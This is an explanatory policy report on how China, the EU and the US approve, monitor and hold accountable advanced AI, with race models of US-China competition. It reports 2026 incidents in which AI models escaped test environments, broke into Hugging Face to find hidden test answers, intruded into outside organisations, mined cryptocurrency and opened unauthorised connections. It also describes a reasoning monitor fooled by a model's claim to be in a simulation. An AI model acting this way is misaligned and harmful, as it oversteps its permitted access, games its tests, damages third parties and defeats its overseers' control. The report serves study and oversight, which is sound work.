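Waymo's record in American cities does not suggest that quicker permission made its cars more dangerous. In Phoenix and Austin, where the rules were light, its cars were in 0.56 and 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, 71% and 84% fewer than local human drivers. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, where California's approval process took longer, they were in 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, 90% and 65% fewer than local human drivers.

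But light rules also affect which companies come. Arizona welcomed the Uber test cars that California had turned away in December 2016, and one of them killed Elaine Herzberg fifteen months later. Her death is the clearest case of one that a stricter state's rules might have prevented. Strict rules don't guarantee safety, though, since California had licensed Cruise.

China's fast building projects have mixed safety records. In August 1975 the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in Henan collapsed in a typhoon, killing at least 26,000 people. The region had built dams quickly in the 1950s, and Chen Xing, a hydrologist who criticised the programme, lost his post. The government kept the death toll secret for years. High-speed rail has a much better record. After a crash near Wenzhou in 2011, the government lowered top speeds and paused approvals, then resumed building. The network had reached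 about 45,000 kilometres by the end of 2023, and no crash on that scale is known to have happened since 2011.

Delay can also cause harm if the new technology is safer. If a city held back 100 million miles of robotaxi driving, half of it without passengers, people would travel the 50 million passenger miles in ordinary cars. At the rates in Waymo's data, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over those miles, while the robotaxis would have had about 67 over the full 100 million. The delay would therefore lead to about 120 more injury crashes. If the robotaxis had instead crashed at three times the human rate per mile, they would have had about 1,130 injury crashes, and the delay would have prevented more than 900. A government therefore needs to know the fleet's true crash rate to tell whether delay would cause or prevent injuries.

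## How governments approve and monitor advanced AI

Advanced AI has no safety measure equivalent to a robotaxi's crash rate per kilometre. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which are models that work through a task in many steps, for example by running programs or using websites. A chatbot's answer and a ten-hour programming job have no common unit of use, and the harms that worry governments most, such as an attack on a power grid, are too rare to have a measurable rate.

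### Why a city pilot cannot contain a model

Wuhan and Phoenix could limit the damage from an unsafe robotaxi by restricting where it drove. An AI developer's closest equivalent to a pilot area is a test environment, a group of computers that should have no internet connection. According to The Next Web, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped one and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the hidden answers to their test. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and the models could have broken into a company in any country.

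Officials can order a robotaxi fleet off the road, but they cannot recall copies of an AI model that people have already downloaded. Many of the best Chinese models, and some American ones, are available for anyone to download. A permit freeze like the one after the Wuhan stoppage would stop new services but leave those copies running.

A model's failure can be harder to notice than a stalled robotaxi because it may show only in a log that nobody has read. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, found its first three intrusions by searching 141,006 test runs. The intrusions involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Reading the right tests would improve the odds, since four of the six runs were repeats of the same test, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which tests to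 read.

The intrusions also happened during tests, mostly before the models' release. Failures can occur during ordinary work inside a company too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff a model designed for long tasks, then paused access after seeing kinds of failure that its usual tests had missed. Most government rules begin at release, but a licence required only then would have come too late for any of this.

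| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Registration and a safety test for services open to the public | None, though the Commission can keep a model off the market | None by law, though developers may give the government early access |
| Who can object | Users, through complaints to officials | Anyone, through a complaint to the AI Office, and often in court | States, voters, and people or groups that courts allow to sue |
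| Who learns of failures | Cyberspace officials, within hours | The AI Office, in confidence | California officials in the gravest cases, and the public if the company chooses |
| Who pays for harm | The provider, usually only if at fault | The provider, under national and EU law | The provider, under state law |

### China: registration and adoption targets

China has the strictest rule on release. Since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion. Officials interpret that condition broadly. Before registering, the company tests the model against a 2024 standard that lists 31 risks, most of them about what the model writes. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95%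 of the questions it should refuse, and it may refuse no more than 5% of harmless ones.

Registration slowed Chinese companies at first. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, 168 days later. Americans had been using ChatGPT without government approval since November 2022. Registration soon became less of an obstacle, and the CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

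The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. They focus mainly on harmful content, so a model could pass the test and still behave recklessly as an agent.

Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata label. The EU began enforcing similar duties in August 2026.

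China also sets targets for adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70% use of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that rise implies a steepness of

k = (ln 9 - ln(7/3)) / 3 = 0.45

At that rate, use would rise from 10% to 90% in about ten years, compared with the 17-year median that Greene and colleagues found for digital technologies. The plan does not define what counts as use, which leaves officials room to report success. If their superiors judge them on adoption, they may also be slow to pass on bad news, as officials were when provinces had ceilings on accident deaths.

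### The European Union: no licence, strong powers

In the EU, developers don't need approval to release a model, but the AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026). A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

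Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), inspectors can demand a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They can also ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, and make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors looked at. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious harm.

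The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the part on general-purpose models until more than five years later. China's 2023 rules took four months to go from published draft to law. Much of the difference comes from the number of bodies that had to agree, since the AI Act needed approval from the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments. The Act also covers far more, and the Commission's first draft predated ChatGPT, so legislators had to add general-purpose models partway through.

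Enforcement is much more centralised. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and no member state can veto its decisions, although companies can challenge them in court. The Commission may be short of staff. Before its new powers took effect, about 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández.

### The United States: voluntary review and state law

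President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which the government may examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or clearance.

The US government has kept the details of the review confidential. In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the government to release them in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They argued that early access gives officials the power to restrict what the public can use, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. An open political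 system can therefore produce a review that outsiders know less about than they do about China's published test standard.

Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (SpaceX's AI business) signed what the White House calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a plan for audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, each company agreed to hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

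California has the main binding law. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on requiring companies to publish safety plans. One plan can meet the requirements of several governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is meant to satisfy both California and the EU.

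Three federal proposals would go further. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Release | Who tests models | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Needs approval | Independent organisations | In effect formalises the current White House review |
| FRONTIER Act | Government can block dangerous models | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
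| SAFE AI Act | Government can block models, which must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on the pace of development |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft, from June, by House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years. Its preemption clause covered state laws aimed specifically at model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the clause made it harmful overall. Trahan sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which drops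 the clause.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. It would let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it passed, or in mid-2028 if it passed in January 2027. Like the SELF DRIVE Act, all three proposals will have to be reintroduced if this Congress ends without passing them.

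### What the 2026 intrusions revealed about disclosure

The American and British disclosures in 2026 are the best evidence so far of how failures in advanced AI become known. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion in July. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Meta then confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN. In September Google confirmed intrusions at three companies, according to The Indian Express.

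Anthropic published the most. In its September 2026 assessment, it disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent research organisation that was going to investigate the others. By July, therefore, the company had reported at most 75% of its intrusions, even though it held all the records and wanted to find them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

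The September account was also less favourable to Anthropic than the July one. In July the company had described the intrusions as closer to operational failures. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, a misconfiguration had connected them anyway, and they repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. By September Anthropic thought it had given these statements too much weight, and judged that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. In a simulated version of its incident, one model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

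Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It published the full record of the case that worried it most, so outsiders can check its interpretation, and gave METR access to staff and confidential material for at least eight weeks. This is a better public record than Baidu or Wuhan has provided about the 2026 stoppage. But almost all of it, like the Waymo filing in California, comes from the company under scrutiny.

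American law probably did not require the disclosure. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, the theft of a model that leads to injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that increases such a risk. By Anthropic's account, none of its four cases seems to qualify. The companies had other reasons to disclose, because victims might have found out and OpenAI's disclosure had led people to look for similar cases. Those reasons would be weaker for an intrusion that nobody outside the company could trace.

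EU law may have required more, but its reach is disputed. The Act requires reports of serious incidents, and a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient before sending formal requests for information. Lawyers doubt that the Office can go further. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the intrusions could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has also asked whether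 the breaches affected any organisations in the EU, which suggests that it couldn't tell from the public accounts.

China requires faster incident reporting. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a serious cybersecurity incident within an hour, and most other network operators within four. A leak of more than a million people's personal data counts as serious. The reports go to officials, who decide what the public learns. The rules focus on the network that suffers the incident, so a Chinese company whose systems a model had entered would have to report it, but might not know that a model was responsible. A developer whose model broke into a foreign company might not be clearly obliged to report anything.

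No Chinese developer seems to have published an account of a model entering an outside organisation's systems. The nearest case is a short passage in a long technical report from December 2025 on how a team linked to Alibaba built an agent called ROME. The team disclosed that, during training, ROME had begun mining cryptocurrency on the team's computers and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. Officials do not seem to have required the disclosure, so Chinese researchers can evidently publish reports of such incidents when they choose to.

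Other Chinese developers have said nothing publicly, possibly because their models were less capable of intrusions, they run fewer tests of this kind, they have not searched their records, or they told only the authorities. American companies also said nothing until July 2026, although one of Anthropic's intrusions dated from January. Outsiders can test the Chinese models that are available to download, but those tests cannot show what happened inside a developer's own systems.

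### Complaints and lawsuits

The EU's enforcement system gives people several ways to raise concerns about AI. Anyone can report a suspected violation to the AI Office, and people who work with AI developers can do so confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts can also send the Commission a formal alert about a model if a simple majority agrees, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models.

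Chinese law also lets users complain to officials about AI services. Ordinary users can report a false answer or an offensive image, but they have no way to know about a failure during training.

On 12 November 2026, American nonprofit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking to stop further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported. San Francisco's suit over robotaxis asked a court to overturn a regulator's decision. Here no regulator has approved anything, so the judges would have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, which courts are usually reluctant to do. An order could bind only the companies named in the suit, though they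 include most of the leading American developers.

Objectors have had more success against the buildings than the models, as the votes on data centres showed.

### Who pays when a model does harm

The probability that a victim recovers its losses (π in the earlier formula) is probably low for intrusions of this kind, because the victim has to notice the breach and learn which company's model caused it. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its four cases. But a developer that notifies victims makes it easier for them to sue, which gives it a reason to search its records less carefully.

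A victim that knows whom to sue still faces legal obstacles.

- In the United States, computer crime law generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access, which would be hard to show where the developer's instructions had described a simulation. The victim could sue for negligence under state law instead.
- In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, so a hacked company could not use it. It also applies to products on the market, and a model in a test may not be one.
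- In China, a Hangzhou court ruled in one of the first cases about a chatbot's errors that the chatbot was a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove that its provider was at fault. The chatbot had given wrong information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The user lost.

The SAFE AI Act would make American developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give companies a reason to pay for better containment even if no regulator asked for it, provided that victims found out about those actions.

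Fines are the other incentive. California can fine a large developer, defined as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation. Each fine is therefore at most 0.2% of the developer's yearly revenue, while the EU can fine up to 3%. Neither California nor the EU has yet imposed a fine over the 2026 intrusions.

### Pauses that companies chose

No government ordered a halt after the intrusions, whereas China had halted robotaxi permits. Companies decided for themselves whether to pause. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and set a new rule for its monitoring tools, according to Fortune (2026). The tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a worrying action, and staff must stop the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The runs in Anthropic's cases lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours,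 so stopping them within an hour of detection would have prevented most of the activity if the monitor had noticed it early.

Harmful behaviour by AI models can be hard to detect. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, using records of intrusions by its own models. The monitor would have missed the worst intrusion because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

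OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October 2026, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

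Anthropic was slower to pause. In August it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That argument looked weaker after the company reported in September that its audits had missed the problem. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

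A company can stop within minutes because its engineers know what went wrong and it needs nobody else's consent, but it can also restart without consent. No outside body had to confirm that the fault was gone when OpenAI resumed in October, and Chinese ministries didn't have to explain why robotaxi permits resumed. Unlike China's permit freeze, a pause by one company also leaves its competitors free to continue.

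## What regime differences imply for races to deploy advanced AI

When a company or country pauses, its competitors can carry on. President Trump has rejected calls for a pause because he thinks restrictions would give China an edge, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). A broader argument, which depends on five claims, is that autocracies deploy technology faster because few people can object, so democracies must cut safeguards or lose.

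- Autocracies deploy new technology faster than democracies.
- Safeguards cause much of the democracies' delay.
- Whoever gets ahead first keeps the advantage.
- Victory for the other side would be about as bad as an AI disaster.
- The other side will not slow down, whatever the democracies do.

Technologies have on average spread faster in democracies, so the cross-country data do not support the claim that autocracies deploy them faster. The claim that autocracies have weaker safeguards is doubtful for AI, because China requires companies to test and register a public chatbot before release, while American law requires no approval.

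Safeguards slow development somewhat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic's six-week training delay amounts to between 12% and 23% of such a lead. If American companies trained two generations of models a year and delayed each by six weeks, they would use up a six-month lead in just over two years, assuming that Chinese companies did not slow down too. Democracies therefore have room for some caution now, but how long they will have it depends on what China does.

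### Building AI and using it

The race to build the most capable AI model and the race to put AI to use depend on different things. Building a model takes chips, electricity, engineers and money, but developers need little government permission, since neither China nor the United States requires a licence for training. Anthropic, which argues that democracies must lead in AI, calls computing power the most important ingredient in building it and thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power.

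The case for an authoritarian advantage in building AI looks weaker when access to chips is considered. The Strategist notes that companies in the UAE could train models on anonymised hospital records, which Western companies would struggle to get. In 2023 a state-funded institute there released Falcon, a language model that matched or beat models from Meta and Google on several measures. But the article adds that Western export restrictions could hold China back, while the UAE could buy the chips it needed. The two authoritarian governments thus had different prospects because of what other countries would sell them. The UAE has not kept up with the leading American and Chinese developers since, so state money and access to data were evidently not enough.

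Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. He told a US congressional commission that widespread use had been central to the rise and fall of great powers, though inventions may matter more for prestige (Ding 2023). On this view, a technology such as electricity makes a country richer once many industries adopt it, which takes decades and requires many engineers who can work with it.

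China looks weaker by this standard than its patents and research spending suggest. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, criticised other assessments of China for concentrating on its capacity to invent. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding compared China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which also invented more than it managed to spread. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and important industrial software. In 2017 the International Telecommunication Union ranked China 80th of 176 countries on access to and use of information technology, and the United States 16th.

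China may be closing the gap. It has installed about half of the world's new industrial robots each year since 2021, according to the International Federation of Robotics. *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, a Sinica podcast interview with Ding, raised the possibility that China's large technology companies and enthusiasm for open-source software are helping it catch up. The figures for generative AI use conflict. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, which is higher than Microsoft's estimate of 28.3% of working-age people in the United States. But Microsoft's estimate for China was well below its US estimate.

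Ding's evidence is also of little use for judging the effect of regime type. China's slow adoption may reflect its lower income, since poorer businesses buy less software under any government, and Ding's explanation is more about skills than about who rules. Daniel Drezner titled his contribution to a review roundtable "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" (Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). If Ding is right, a democracy that wants to stay ahead should train more people to use AI, and cutting safeguards would help little.

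This reasoning may not apply if AI starts to improve itself. Countries that adopted electricity late could still catch up because electricity could not design better generators. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. If that continues, a lead of a few months in building AI could become very large before most businesses have adopted the previous generation. A lasting first-mover advantage is therefore much more plausible in building AI than in using it.

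### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest speed, c - s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s.

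A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 - e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e, called enmity in the paper, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and e = 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only with a safety level below s - 0.3, so winning is worth less than s - 0.3 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5s. The trailing team therefore has no reason to compete if

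0.5s ≥ s - 0.3, or s ≤ 0.6

The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the highest at which it still wins, and the chance of disaster is 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap between the teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the winner's safety level for µ = 1, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Capabilities | Enmity (e) | Teams know both capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know neither |
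|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

When the teams know each other's capabilities, a smaller capability gap makes the winner less safe, because the trailing team is easier to tempt into competing. Doubling the enmity between the teams also halves the leader's safety in this case. When the teams don't know each other's capabilities, the gap has no effect on their choices.

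Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, but this is always true only in comparison with complete ignorance. Averaged over all possible capabilities of two teams, with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if they know both capabilities, 56% if each knows only its own, and zero if they know neither. With e = 1, the figures are 67%, 67% and 50%.

The model supports part of the argument for cutting safeguards. Suppose the leader in the first row chose a safety level of 0.8. The other team could then win with a safety level just under 0.5, and winning that way is worth more to it than the 0.4 it gets from letting the leader win. The chance of disaster would rise from 40% to about 50%, so the leader's extra caution would make everyone less safe. But the leader only has to go down to 0.6, and it could be more careful if it had a larger lead or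 if there were less enmity.

The model assumes a single prize, a single choice of safety level, and no chance to respond later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to maximum speed. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is beyond a safety threshold that rises as research progresses. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, only holding back is stable. In between, either outcome can be stable, so what each firm expects the other to do can decide the result. Faster safety research makes holding back more likely, but even very fast research does not rule out a race.

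Racing can also slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do safety work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. A government that sped up development to protect its lead would therefore know less about safety at each level of capability.

### What regime type changes in the race

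American companies publish more about their failures than Chinese ones, while Chinese companies let anyone download more of their best models. China can therefore learn more about how American models fail, and the United States can learn more about what Chinese models can do. What rivals know about each other also has different effects if they can make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes in its review of race models that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep holding back. Armstrong and colleagues likewise acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with trust, though the teams in their model don't need trust because they cannot make deals.

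China's ministries could probably order domestic developers to stop training AI, as they froze robotaxi permits. The American government has no such general power over AI, but Congress could grant one, as it did for aircraft, so the difference depends on law as well as regime type.

An autocracy does not necessarily accept more risk of public harm than a democracy. China reacted more strictly to the Wuhan stoppage than California did to the San Francisco blackout. An AI system that escaped human control would also threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Officials might tolerate more harm if they could hide it, but few could hide a disaster as large as the race models assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. That could happen under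 either kind of government.

**Dislike of the other side winning.** Regime type may affect the race most through this factor. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, and someone who believes this has an e close to 1. In the example with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%. Fear of losing to an autocracy could therefore make the race more dangerous even if autocracies deploy technology no faster than democracies.

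Sharing the gains from AI would reduce e, the enmity between competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same race model to firms that commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. A similar commitment between governments would be hard to enforce, because the winner would have the power to break it. It would also do little to reassure people who fear the winner's political system more than its wealth.

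### What each side has proposed

Amodei's September essay called for slower progress in AI capabilities but not for an end to training. It proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, it argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. It supported cooperation with China on safety but also continued export controls on chips.

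China sees this combination as an attempt to hold it back. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the first essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The ministry said that all parties should work together. In the race model, export controls help keep the gap wide, which lets the leader be more careful. But if China slowed down while the controls remained, it would be accepting second place.

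The Trump administration has generally favoured speed. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the September accord as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves. The accord covers audits, internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, a week after agreeing to talks with President Xi Jinping on AI's risks (The Star (2026), *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

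Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but some people who want AI development to slow down have criticised it. Karpf agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

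By December the two sides sounded somewhat closer. The News International reported that Amodei said he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China" but thought one was very unlikely. Asked about this, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for a global framework based on broad consensus and for measures to stop AI "getting out of control". Mao did not say China would accept a pause, so it remains uncertain whether China would slow down if the United States did.

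### Checking a promise and keeping it

The two-team example shows why both sides might want an agreement and why one might break it. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and e = 0.5, the race is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the trailing team. If both agreed to total safety, the leader would win without risk, and these values would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the trailing team could secretly lower its safety to just under 0.7, win, and get almost 0.7.

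Suppose the leader catches this with probability q, and both teams then go back to racing. Cheating does not pay if

0.3q + 0.7(1 - q) ≤ 0.5, or q ≥ 0.5

The required probability equals e whenever the gap is smaller than e, so with e = 0.8 it is 0.8. The more the two sides fear each other's victory, the better their checks need to be. This result goes beyond the paper, whose teams make no agreements. A real government might also face other penalties for cheating.

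If the United States is ahead, China has the greater temptation to cheat in the model, and it is also harder to observe from outside. Journalists, lawsuits or employees could reveal an American breach. In China, censors could suppress news of a breach and officials could punish those who revealed it. American openness therefore helps China check American compliance but does not help the United States check China's.

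Inspections can make up for this to some extent. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. During the same period, the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of a 1972 convention that had no inspections. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989.

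AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Satellites can spot large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help because they could observe training from inside the company, as bank supervisors observe a bank when they work inside it. But each government would have to let people the other trusts see its companies' most valuable secrets, and neither has offered to.

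A central freeze is easier to impose than a voluntary pause, and perhaps easier to keep, because no Chinese company could openly defy it. But the leaders who ordered it could lift it without explanation, as they apparently did with the robotaxi permit freeze, so a foreign government could not rely on it.

American promises can be easy to abandon. Six companies signed the September accord, and any of them could leave it. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse, because a repeal would have to get past the same veto points as the original bill. A president can drop their own promise at any time, and so can the next president. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran that Barack Obama had made three years earlier without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. China might reasonably want a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

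The two governments have so far agreed to much more modest measures. At the September summit they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua announced the same two measures in *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" while China calls it AI, according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

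US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the United States and China to warn each other quickly about serious incidents involving their own AI models. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the warning channel, which incidents count or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

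Incidents may also involve countries that a channel between Washington and Beijing would not alert. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records.
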